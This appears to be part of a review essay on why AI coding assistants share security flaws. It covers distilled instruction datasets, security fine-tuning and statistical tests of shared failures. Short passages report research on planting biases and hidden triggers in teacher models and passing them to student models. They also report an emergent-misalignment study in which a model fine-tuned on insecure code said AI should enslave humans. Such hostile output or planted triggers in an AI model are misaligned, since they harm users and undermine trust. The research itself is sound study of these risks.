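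Cleaning can also do harm. In the same project, automatically renaming variables and functions lowered the score on one set of problems by about ten percentage points. Another method covered by the review, CleanTest, removes faulty examples from collections of Java tests. It improved most results but reduced how often one model's code compiled by more than 10 percent. A third method, DataRecipe, rewrites training examples. Its corrections brought no significant improvement overall when the researchers tested them separately. A developer who removes insecure code would therefore have to check that the model still works as well afterward, even though cleaning barely reduced performance in *Quality In, Quality Out*.

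Many other papers in the review measure flaws in a model's output and then suggest training data as the cause. One counted code smells in generated programs and proposed uncurated public code as the explanation. The cleaning experiments make such explanations more believable but do not confirm them in any particular case. In the most detailed of these experiments, more than half of the security findings remained after the researchers removed every flagged function from the fine-tuning data.

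## Instruction datasets generated by other models

Filtering public code does not remove flaws that a model learns from another model's answers. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers widely rely on distillation, in which a "teacher" model writes the training answers for a "student", because human-written answers are expensive. If several developers use the same dataset, or different datasets generated by the same teacher, their models can learn the same flaws even if they were pretrained on entirely different code.

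### How developers made the datasets

Model-generated instruction datasets usually start from a few human-written examples. For Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), a general assistant, researchers began with 175 human-written tasks and answers. They showed examples from this set to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it write similar ones, producing 52,000 tasks with answers for less than $500.

Chaudhary's *Code Alpaca* (2023) applied the method to programming. Chaudhary replaced the starting examples with 21 programming tasks, and the same OpenAI model generated 20,000 new tasks and their answers for less than $200. He fine-tuned two of Meta's LLaMA models on them. The documentation describes no check of the answers and lists evaluation of the models as "still a todo".

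In *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) made Chaudhary's tasks harder with a method called Code Evol-Instruct. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite each task in one of five ways, such as adding a requirement, demanding a faster program or including faulty code as a distraction. GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned a model on all the data collected so far, and they stopped when its score on a separate set of problems fell. The final dataset has about 78,000 task-answer pairs. BigCode's StarCoder solved 34 percent of the HumanEval problems before this training and 57 percent after.

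The tasks in both datasets derive from a handful of examples, whereas OSS-Instruct starts from public code. Its developers took short snippets from StarCoder's training data, a subset of The Stack, and had GPT-3.5 write and solve a programming task inspired by each one. They trained their Magicoder models on the resulting 75,000 pairs. The snippet was in GPT-3.5's prompt when it wrote the answer, so an insecure pattern in the snippet could influence the answer directly.

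OpenCodeInstruct, which Nvidia released in 2025 as the largest open dataset of its kind, combines these methods on a much larger scale:

1. The researchers extracted documented Python functions from The Stack v2, checked their types and removed duplicates.
2. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba, wrote a task inspired by each function. This produced 1.43 million tasks, to which the researchers added 25,443 problems from programming competitions.
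3. A model altered these tasks and combined them into nearly 9 million new ones. About 5 million were left after filtering.
4. Alibaba's code model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote an answer to each task.
5. The same code model wrote ten tests for each answer and graded it for correctness, for meeting the requirements and for handling unusual input.

In step 4, the code model received the task but not the original function. A formatted SQL query in The Stack can lead to a task about databases, but whether the answer contains such a query therefore depends on the code the Qwen model tends to generate.

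| Dataset | Pairs | Author of the answers | Checks on the answers | Models its developers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca | 20,000 | text-davinci-003 | None described | LLaMA 7B and 13B |
| Code Evol-Instruct | about 78,000 | GPT-3.5 | Only the trained model's overall score | StarCoder 15B, CodeLlama 34B |
| OSS-Instruct | 75,000 | GPT-3.5 | Removal of duplicates and benchmark problems | CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
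| OpenCodeInstruct | 5 million | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Tests and grades by the same model | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, several sizes |

None of the four recipes includes a security check. Even the functional checks in OpenCodeInstruct are weak, because one model generated the answers, the tests and the grades. Ahmad and colleagues note that a model tends to rate its own output favorably. They published the test results with the answers but did not filter by them, so the dataset contains answers that failed every test.

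A student trained on 500,000 answers that had failed all their tests still solved 80.0 percent of the HumanEval problems, compared with 83.1 percent for one trained on answers that had passed. Some of the tests were probably wrong, so some of the failed answers may have been correct. Even so, a good HumanEval score is evidently a poor guide to whether the training answers were correct, and it would be an even poorer guide to whether they were secure.

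### No direct security scan

Nobody appears to have published a security scan of the answers in any of these four datasets. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest figure, reporting that only about 0.7 percent of a standard instruction dataset can trigger known weaknesses. This figure measures how often the dataset's tasks lead a model to write vulnerable code, so it does not describe the dataset's own answers.

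If the same rate held for the answers in OpenCodeInstruct, about 35,000 of the 5 million would be vulnerable, but the true number could be quite different. In the comparison by Cotroneo and colleagues, Semgrep flagged 5.7 percent of the Python functions that the same Qwen model wrote. At that rate, it would flag 285,000 of the answers. But those functions came from real software projects, which are more likely than programming exercises to handle files, passwords and databases.

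A low rate also has a drawback, because it means the dataset has few tasks from which a student model could learn to write secure code. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data underrepresents the specific situations in which many weaknesses arise.

### How a teacher's habit reaches its students

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers works like pretraining on a corpus, in that the student's loss is smallest when it copies the frequencies in the data. Suppose a teacher writes the unsafe version of some operation in 40 percent of its answers. One student, pretrained on fairly careful code, starts at 20 percent and another starts at 60. A simple way to describe the effect of fine-tuning is

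s′ = s + λ(t − s),

where t is the teacher's unsafe share, s and s′ are the student's share before and after, and λ is how far the student moves toward the teacher. With λ = 0.5, the students end up at 30 and 50 percent. The first has become less secure and the second more secure, and the gap between them has halved.

OpenCodeInstruct is a real example of the setup. Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models on this dataset, which contains answers written by Alibaba's model. They measured how well the fine-tuned models' programs worked but not how secure they were.

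Experiments with planted habits confirm that a teacher model can pass on specific errors. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small teacher to continue "th" with "a" instead of "e", and its students made the same mistake more often than students without that teacher. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) planted a bias in a teacher by slightly altering its instruction data. In tests on both text and code, the students picked up the bias and showed it in a larger share of their answers than the teacher did.

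Other planted traits mostly fail to spread. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that the effects of common poisoning attacks became much weaker or vanished when one model's output served as training data for the next. The attacker in that study could not control the questions put to the first model, and content that appears only in response to a rare question seldom ends up in the training data.

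The form of distillation also matters. A student can learn from the teacher's text alone, as with all four instruction datasets, or learn to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible token. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests transferred to the student only weakly through text but much more strongly through probabilities.

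A vulnerable idiom is more like the bias than the hidden trigger, because it can appear without a secret phrase in any task where it is one way to do the job. It should therefore survive in text whenever the dataset has enough such tasks. But none of these experiments traced an ordinary insecure habit from teacher to student. A direct test would take two teachers that write insecure code at different rates, have them answer the same tasks, train a separate copy of one student on each teacher's answers, and compare the copies.

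A teacher model could also pass on a particular vulnerable file. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher reproduces parts of its own training data, every student trained on its output is exposed to that data. A developer who had removed a file from the pretraining corpus could reintroduce it this way, though exact reproduction of code appears to be rare.

### What ordinary instruction tuning does to security

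Instruction data without any security focus has made some models safer. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) compares six models before and after such training. Three code models trained on 33,000 pairs from an open version of Code Evol-Instruct, and three general models trained on 18,000 conversations between users and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. All six then wrote programs for 60 tasks that invite particular weaknesses, and CodeQL checked the programs that compiled. The last column gives the results when the researchers added security examples, a method they call SafeCoder:

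| Model | Secure programs before tuning | After ordinary tuning | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| StarCoder 3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

Ordinary tuning raised the share of secure programs by 3 to 10 percentage points for every model. One possible reason is that the teacher models wrote safer code than the average public repository contains, but the researchers did not test that. Roughly a third of the programs were still vulnerable.

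Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, got less favorable results with Code Alpaca. They fine-tuned one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on Code Alpaca and a second copy on programs that GPT-4o had helped to create and that a separate model had judged free of vulnerabilities:

| Measure | Before | After Code Alpaca | After vetted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure completions, 54 original tasks | 42.6% | 40.7% | 63.0% |
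| Secure completions, 270 harder tasks | 58.9% | 49.6% | 76.3% |
| Vulnerable programs repaired | 43.0% | 6.1% | 24.5% |
| Security score on CyberSecEval | 23.4 | 29.1 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 14.5% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The model wrote only one fewer secure program on the 54 original tasks, but 25 fewer on the 270 harder ones. Mou and colleagues conclude that training on code data without a rigorous security review can make a model less secure. Their results on CyberSecEval, an outside benchmark, conflict with this conclusion, because the model improved more there after training on Code Alpaca than after training on the vetted code.

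The grading may explain part of the contradiction. On the first three measures, the model that judged the output had also selected the vetted training programs, and it agreed with human experts only 74 to 78 percent of the time. The vetted code therefore had an advantage on those measures that it did not have on CyberSecEval.

The fall in repairs probably has little to do with insecure examples, because training on the vetted code also lowered the repair rate. Both datasets consist mainly of requests to write code, and training on them may have weakened the model's ability to follow a request to fix it. When Mou and colleagues added examples of vulnerability detection to the vetted code, the repair rate recovered from 24.5 to 32.9 percent.

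The two studies also started from different kinds of models. SafeCoder used models with little or no instruction tuning, whereas Meta had already tuned Llama 2 Chat extensively. An inexpensive dataset of 20,000 answers may improve on raw public code but be worse than a careful company's own training.

Training on insecure answers can also change how a model behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained vulnerabilities without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent deception seems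 to matter more than the insecure code itself. Because the training answers were vulnerable by design, the experiment does not establish that the scattered flaws in an ordinary code dataset would have this effect.

### Adding security examples

SafeCoder shows that a small number of examples can change the code a model writes. The researchers searched 145 million GitHub commits for security fixes. Keyword filters left 150,000 candidates, of which CodeQL could analyze about 25,000 and confirmed 1,211 as fixes. After removing surplus examples of two overrepresented weaknesses, the researchers had 465 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Adding an earlier dataset brought the total to 1,268.

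During training, SafeCoder raises the probability of the tokens in the fixed function and lowers the probability of those in the vulnerable one. It does this only for the tokens that differ. If a single token decides between the two versions and the unsafe one has probability q, the loss for a pair is

−log(1 − q) − log(1 − q) = −2 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0. In pretraining the best value of q was the unsafe version's share of the corpus, but here that share no longer appears in the formula.

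Both parts of the method improved security. With the full method, 92.1 percent of StarCoder 1B's programs were secure. The share was 87.0 percent when the researchers did not train it against the vulnerable versions, and 79.9 percent when they trained it on whole functions instead of only the tokens that differed between versions. The model's programs worked about as well as those it wrote after ordinary tuning.

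The gains mostly did not carry over to weakness types missing from the training examples. On those types, the share of StarCoder 1B's code that was secure fell from 61.4 to 57.4 percent, CodeLlama and Phi-2 hardly changed, and only Mistral clearly improved, from 57.7 to 67.4 percent. The high scores in the main test also call for some caution, because CodeQL both selected the training examples and graded the output.

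Real security fixes are scarce, so Xu and colleagues had models generate the examples for ProSec. They combined ordinary programming tasks with descriptions from the CWE list to create tasks that are easy to solve insecurely. These tasks led to 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary instruction data. When an analyzer found a weakness in a model's answer, the researchers gave the model the code and the finding and asked it to fix the code. They then trained it to prefer the repaired version to its first answer.

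The resulting dataset was seven times the size of SafeCoder's. Models trained on it were 25 to 35 percent more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's examples, and just as good at ordinary programming. The method works only because the models could often repair a flaw once it was pointed out. They had evidently already learned the secure version but still wrote the insecure one by default.

Xu and colleagues also had to keep the model from using safety functions where they weren't needed. If one appeared only in the preferred answers, the model might start calling it everywhere, even in a program that just prints text to the screen. They therefore added ordinary tasks for which the ordinary answer was preferred.

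*Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes another dataset that a model generated from CWE descriptions, this one checked with SonarQube and CodeQL. The method doesn't require a repository of past fixes, so it can cover a new weakness as soon as someone describes it.

The training method can matter as much as the examples. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight older code models on the same 140,668 Python files, which they had checked with three analyzers and partly by hand. They compared seven methods that train only a few parameters. The most effective was prompt-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and learns a short series of numbers to place before every request.

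In the best case, the share of programs that both compiled and passed the security check rose from 67.3 to 80.9 percent. About half of that gain came from more programs compiling. Among programs that compiled, the secure share rose from 77.5 to 84.7 percent. Prompt-tuning improved this share for all eight models, by 5 to 17 percentage points, but some other methods using the same training files made some models worse.

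The benefit varied greatly by type of weakness. SQL and command injection fell by about 92 percent, while path traversal and hardcoded credentials barely changed. Lee and colleagues think this is because injection flaws have a recognizable form, while the danger of a file path or string depends on the rest of the program. As with SafeCoder, the researchers measured these results with static analyzers they had also used to prepare the training data.

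Lee and colleagues report an even larger effect from sampling temperature. For the best model before fine-tuning, the secure share was 36 percent at a temperature of 0 and 80 percent at 1. The direction of the effect fits the idea that a low temperature favors whatever is most common in the training data. Its size is doubtful, because the study gives an overall share of 67 percent but its results for the six temperatures average 62 percent.

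### What this means for shared pretraining data

Two models with identical pretraining can differ greatly in how often they write secure code. StarCoder 1B was pretrained on The Stack, including any vulnerable files BigCode had left in it. It wrote secure programs 63 percent of the time after ordinary tuning and 92 percent of the time after tuning with SafeCoder.

Later training can also make models with different pretraining more alike. The six models in the SafeCoder study produced secure code 55.5 to 67.1 percent of the time before tuning, and 89.2 to 93.0 percent of the time with SafeCoder. Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, since scores near 100 percent leave little room to differ.

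Pretraining probably still strongly influences weaknesses that later training does not cover, such as the types missing from SafeCoder's examples. But if two assistants share a flaw, the cause may be a common teacher model or a gap in the security training of both, rather than common files from GitHub. Outsiders can rarely check because, as Ahmad and colleagues note, the developers of many strong code models, including DeepSeek-Coder, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, have not published their instruction datasets.

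## Whether different assistants make the same security mistakes

Researchers don't need to see any training data to compare the code that different models write, and they usually find that the models make similar mistakes. According to the fourth premise, this happens because the models learned from the same code. To test this, researchers have to show that the models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, and then rule out other causes.

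### How much agreement chance predicts

Suppose two models attempt the same T tasks, and one writes flawed code on F₁ of them and the other on F₂. If their failures are independent, the expected number of tasks on which both fail is

E = F₁ × F₂ / T.

The actual number varies around this by chance. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, who studied programming errors in general, measure how far a result lies from E in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is

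Var = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).

If two models each fail on 20 of the same 100 tasks, the expected number of shared failures by chance is 20 × 20 / 100 = 4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Twelve shared failures would be about 5 standard deviations above the expected number and would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

If 60 of the tasks offer no opportunity for a security flaw (sorting a list, for example), all the failures fall among the other 40. Chance then predicts 20 × 20 / 40 = 10 shared failures, so 12 is only 1.2 standard deviations above that, and chance would produce 12 or more about one time in six. Both calculations use the same models and output, and differ only in which tasks could have gone wrong.

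*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the general version of this point, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee on human programmers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies it to a model that writes code and another that checks it, but it works equally well for two models that write code. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model fails on a given task, then across all tasks

P(both fail) = average(p₁) × average(p₂) + Cov(p₁, p₂).

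The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the same tasks are hard for both models. In the example, each model fails half the time on 40 tasks and never on the other 60. Each model's average failure rate is 0.2, the product of the two rates is 0.04, and the covariance is 0.06, which gives 4 + 6 = 10 expected shared failures per 100 tasks.

A positive covariance does not explain why the tasks are hard for both models, so it cannot show whether shared training data is the reason.

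### How often current models write flawed code

The expected overlap also depends on how often each model fails. Two models that each fail on 45 percent of tasks will both fail on about 20 percent by chance. If they each fail on 90 percent, they will both fail on 81 percent.

No published test appears to give an overall flaw rate for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026. The broadest figure dates from 2025, when the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks. Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* reports that Veracode found vulnerabilities in 45 percent of cases, and that the company's technology chief said the models were not getting better at avoiding them.

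Surikov and Checkmarx found vulnerability rates between 46 and 75 percent in newer models, but on tasks chosen because they make security mistakes likely. If one in ten everyday requests were of this kind, and a model failed on 45 percent of them, those failures would make up only 4.5 percent of its answers.

When models have high flaw rates, their results can match by chance. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (Peng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) used a language model to judge 3,700 pieces of code from five open models. The requests came from LLMSecEval, a benchmark of tasks prone to particular weaknesses. All five models got the same result on 65.5 percent of the requests.

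If each model had failed on half the requests, independently of the others, all five would have agreed on only 6 percent. But *Security of LLM-generated Code*, which tested seven tools from 2024 on 81 Python requests from the same benchmark, reports at least one vulnerability in 85 to 90 percent of the programs from six of the tools, and in 73 percent of those from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. Five independent models that each failed 90 percent of the time would agree on 59 percent of the requests, not far from 65.5 percent. This comparison is rough because the two studies graded the code differently. Peng and colleagues also found that requests involving databases or authentication were especially likely to lead to many kinds of flaw, which suggests that the task matters a great deal.

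### Comparisons of security flaws

In the largest comparison, *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) had nine models write 331,000 C programs from neutral requests that contained no examples. They then checked the programs using formal verification, in which a tool works through a program's possible executions up to a fixed length, looking for errors such as writing outside a buffer or computing a number too large to store. At least 62 percent of the programs were vulnerable. The models had similar vulnerability rates and made broadly the same kinds of error.

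*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verification tool, describes the results from this line of datasets differently, reporting that flaw rates varied substantially with the model and the prompt. Both accounts agree that the errors were mainly buffer overflows, unchecked arithmetic and misused pointers. The survey adds that human programmers make the same errors.

This similarity is easy to explain without shared files. A C program that adds two input numbers can overflow unless it first checks their size, and programmers often omit that check, so models could learn the omission from different files. Similar overall failure rates are also weak evidence that models fail on the same tasks. If two models each fail on 62 percent of a set of tasks, they must both fail on at least 24 percent of it, and they would both fail on about 38 percent if their failures were independent. A researcher would have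 to compare the models task by task to show more overlap than that.

Mou and colleagues published results by type of weakness for 20 models in May 2025. Each model completed 18 programs for each of 18 weaknesses. These are the shares of secure programs for six of them, with averages calculated from the published scores:

| Weakness | Least secure model | Most secure model | Average of 20 models |
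|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 6% | 33% | 19% |
| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | 6% | 50% | 35% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 28% | 50% | 39% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 22% | 83% | 55% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 89% | 100% | 98% |

The weaknesses in the first three rows were the most common for almost every model. Even the model that was best at avoiding command injection did far worse on it than the worst model did on SQL injection. However, the 18 tasks for each weakness were variations on only three original situations. If those three were difficult, all 18 would be difficult for every model. Some of the 20 models are also too closely related to count as separate cases. Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2, for example, and both are on the list.

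How often each idiom appears in public code does not easily explain the last row. Half of the human answers in Rashidi's Stack Overflow sample did not parameterize their queries, yet all 20 models avoided SQL injection nearly every time. SQL injection is one of the most widely taught weaknesses, so the models' training data may include many warnings about it, and developers may have specifically trained the models to avoid it.

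Models from the same developer can also differ sharply. On null pointer tasks, 83 percent of the programs Qwen1.5 7B wrote were secure, compared with only 28 percent for the larger Qwen1.5 14B. Alibaba presumably trained the two on similar data. With 18 tasks per model and many possible comparisons, some large gaps will appear by chance, but a shared origin does not guarantee the same flaws.

### Three assistants and nine scripts

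Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, ran a smaller study of products that office workers use. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three Python scripts, one to collect product prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. Anthropic's Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and merged duplicate findings, which left 17 kinds of flaw. Nine of the 17 appeared in code from all three assistants.

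The assistants' scripts contained 13, 14 and 12 of the 17 kinds. If each assistant had drawn its flaws from the list at random, the expected number in all three would be

17 × (13/17) × (14/17) × (12/17) ≈ 7.6,

so nine is hardly surprising. But the list contains only flaws that turned up in at least one script. Compared with the hundreds of weaknesses in the CWE catalogue, nine in common would look extraordinary. The verdict depends on how many flaws the scripts could realistically have contained, and nobody knows that number.

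Kahn and Hastings also conclude that no assistant wrote safer code than the others, but their method could hardly have shown a difference in the number of flaws. They told Claude Code to list at most five problems per script, and it listed 45 in nine scripts, so it reached the limit every time. A script with twenty flaws would have received the same count as a script with five. Each assistant answered each request only once, and nobody confirmed the findings by hand.

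Several of the shared flaws follow almost directly from the prompts. The researchers asked for a price collector that takes a web address from its user. Claude Code faulted all three versions for accepting any address, because an attacker could point the script at a company's internal network. The prompt also specified the Python library `requests`, which waits indefinitely for a reply unless the program sets a time limit. A missing time limit is among the 17 flaws. Kahn and Hastings attribute the risk to the type of task rather than to any particular model.

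### What models share and where they differ

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's pattern of flaws is specific to that model. They used six models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to generate 1,050 programs, mostly multi-file web applications. They ran CodeQL and Semgrep on the code and recorded which findings tended to occur with which features, such as a login form or a file upload. They used the resulting profile of each model to predict the findings in other applications by the same model.

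They then repeated the predictions with a different model's profile. Coverage is the share of an application's findings that the prediction included. Under Semgrep, it fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points. They also describe this as a 1.36-fold drop. Together, the two figures imply a fall from about 62 to about 46 percent.

Another model's profile therefore kept about three quarters of the coverage, which is much better than guessing. In a separate test without the three most common findings, a random list of the same length covered 7 percent, while the right profile covered 53 percent. The six models evidently share a large part of their flaws, while the 16.4 points reflect habits of individual models.

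This measurement can't identify what causes the similarities and differences between the profiles. Certain mistakes are easy to make in a login form whoever writes it, which would make the profiles similar. Differences in pretraining data, later training or model size could make them different. In a manual check, 82 percent of CodeQL's findings and 74 percent of Semgrep's were insecure patterns, so the profiles also include some harmless coding habits that the analyzers flagged by mistake.

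The wording of the request also affected which flaws appeared. Kordonsky and colleagues rephrased tasks without changing their meaning and scored how far each model's flaws persisted. The scores ranged from 12 percent for Grok to 36 percent for Composer, the model behind Cursor. A flaw that disappears when someone rephrases the request is not a fixed pattern learned from the training data.

### Shared failures in ordinary programming

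The best measurements of agreement beyond chance come from studies of whether programs work. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They chose problems of medium difficulty because overlap in failures is hard to measure when nearly all programs succeed or nearly all fail. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and recorded which of the remaining tests each program failed.

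Pairs of programs for the same problem failed the same tests more often than expected by chance. On ordinary inputs, the overlap averaged 2.0 standard deviations above the expected level, and the excess was statistically significant for 66 percent of pairs. On edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows, the average was 3.4 standard deviations. The formula for the expected overlap assumes that all tests are equally hard. The researchers separated the edge cases for this reason, but some tests within each group will still be harder than others.

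To measure how overlapping failures affect reliability, the researchers combined programs by majority vote. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five from different models. It would have risen to about 0.95 if the failures had been independent, so voting achieved only 44 percent of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent. Using different models therefore reduces the overlap but does not eliminate it.

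The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a calculation step by step instead of using a single formula. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

Stronger models' security mistakes generally overlapped less. The overlap between OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.8 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.4 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. A capable model may avoid the simple mistakes that weaker models share, even if it learned from the same public code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Goel and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with errors becoming more correlated as models improved. Their measure is designed for models that choose between given answers, so both results may be right.

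*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defense program without communicating. Those programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents running on 23 models and had them write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test, and the researchers ran each of these on a million random inputs.

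At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The excess is highly statistically significant, but most of it comes from a single misunderstanding. Part of the specification required checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the circle through the points is much larger than necessary, so the program gives the wrong answer.

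The researchers also analyzed each language separately and found 419 shared failures in each, probably on the same inputs. The Rust programs failed only on the two conditions that involve this circle. The 429 coincidences are therefore mostly one error that many programs made, so they don't count as 429 separate signs of agreement.

Smaller groups of failures came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles. Ron and colleagues trace most of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but they say they did not separate out the effects of shared training data and related models. The models may well have learned the wrong circle formula from public code. However, the human programmers in 1986 also made shared mistakes in the geometry, and they could not have learned them from GitHub, which did not exist yet. A difficult specification is enough to produce shared failures,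 but it does not make them inevitable, since none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input.

### Other reasons for agreement

Shared pretraining data is one of at least six possible reasons why models make the same security mistakes. They differ in what a researcher would have to change to make the agreement disappear:

| Possible reason | What to change |
|---|---|
| The request invites the flaw | The wording of the request |
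| The language or library is unsafe unless the programmer takes an extra step | The language or library |
| The models learned from the same teacher model | The source of the instruction data |
| The developers trained against the same weaknesses and missed the same others | The later training |
| The analyzer makes the same mistake about every model | The method of grading |
| The models learned from the same public code | The pretraining data |

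Benchmarks built from known weaknesses tend to include requests that invite those weaknesses. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, wrote 84 requests for C and C++ programs this way and gave them to ten models. One request was for a program that stores a password and then clears it from memory. In C, the natural way to clear it is to call `memset`, but a compiler may delete that call because the program never reads the memory again, which leaves the password in place. Ten models could all make this mistake independently, as could ten human programmers. Shahid and colleagues mention vulnerable training code as a possible cause of the flaws they found, but they compared finished models and did not test this explanation.

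Most requests also leave security out. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had models write a warning about likely weaknesses before writing the code. This reduced insecure output by 1.9 percent on average and by 12.4 percent for GPT-4o. Precise and relevant warnings helped more. GPT-4o could evidently identify some weaknesses that it included in its code when the request did not mention them. But the average effect was small, so leaving security out of requests explains only part of the problem.

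Some flaws come from unsafe defaults, such as the missing time limit in `requests`, but the most common one in *Security of LLM-generated Code* does not. The programs the tools wrote often switched on debug mode in Flask, a Python library for web applications. This mode lets a visitor run commands on the server. Flask leaves it off by default, so the models added the flaw themselves, presumably because so many example programs switch it on. CodeWhisperer was the only one of the seven tools that never did so. The researchers think Amazon designed CodeWhisperer to avoid this flaw, which would mean that a tool's developer can remove a widespread flaw without changing the public code behind it.

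Distillation from a common teacher could give models the same flaws, but none of these comparisons tested for it. Similar later training could also explain why models share strengths and weaknesses. If every developer trains against SQL injection and few train against unsafe file uploads, even models with entirely different pretraining data would show the pattern that Mou and colleagues found.

Grading errors can make assistants' security mistakes look more or less alike than they are. Mou and colleagues found that the share of code CodeQL rated secure was 34 to 37 percentage points higher than the share human experts rated secure, because CodeQL missed so many flaws. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses studied. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for those six, although it was also one of the tools they were testing.

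False alarms can make different assistants appear to share security mistakes. *AI Code Security Study 2026* (2026), from the security-tools website AppSec Santa, found that the number of command-injection flaws fell sharply once someone reviewed the alarms. Many of the flagged programs passed the command and its arguments as a list, which prevents the attack.

The clearest sign that assistants draw on common conventions comes from the choice of random seed, which has nothing to do with security. Programs that use random numbers often set a seed so that the results can be repeated, and almost any number will do. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a site for data scientists. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT appeared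 in November 2022 to 92 percent by May 2026. The share was already rising before ChatGPT appeared, but much more slowly, and programs whose comments looked AI-written were more likely to use 42.

Neither difficulty nor a library default explains this convergence on 42, which is no easier to write than 7. Human programmers followed the convention first, so the models very likely learned it from public code. That does not identify a shared dataset, since any large sample of public code would contain the same convention. Many contestants may also have used the same assistant.

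Burtch found no similar convergence in the overall methods that contestants chose. He suggests that people choose the method themselves and leave details such as the seed to the assistant, which fills in common defaults. People often leave security checks to the assistant too. If it also fills those in with common defaults, unrelated programs will have the same gaps even when they are based on quite different ideas.

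### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out whether shared files cause shared flaws, a researcher could train small models from scratch on separate collections of code:

1. Divide public code into two pools, A and B, with no file in common. All near-duplicates of a file have to go into the same pool.
2. Train two models on each pool, with the same design and the same later training. Start each from different random settings, so that two models from one pool are not simply copies.
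3. Give all four models the same tasks, several times each, and attack the resulting programs or have experts review them.
4. Count the shared failures of models from the same pool and of models from different pools.

The tasks, libraries, later training and grading are the same for every pair of assistants, so any agreement they cause appears both in pairs trained on the same pool of files and in pairs trained on different pools. Any additional agreement within a pool must come from the files in that pool.

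Suppose each model fails on 30 of 100 tasks, so two models would share about 9 failures by chance. If models from the same pool share 18 and models from different pools share 17, then 8 of the 9 excess failures occur without any common file, and only one comes from sharing a dataset. If models from different pools share only 10, then 8 of the 9 come from sharing a dataset, and the fourth premise is largely right.

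A high count between pools would still leave two explanations. The models could have learned the same flaw from different files, since both pools contain the same common habits, or the tasks could be hard. To test this, the researcher could replace a vulnerable idiom with its safe version throughout both pools and train the models again. If the shared flaw disappears, the models learned it from common practice. If it remains, the cause is the task or something else the models share.

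The same method works for later training. The researcher could fine-tune one model from each pool on answers from one teacher, fine-tune the others on answers from a different teacher, and compare pairs that share a pool, a teacher, both or neither.

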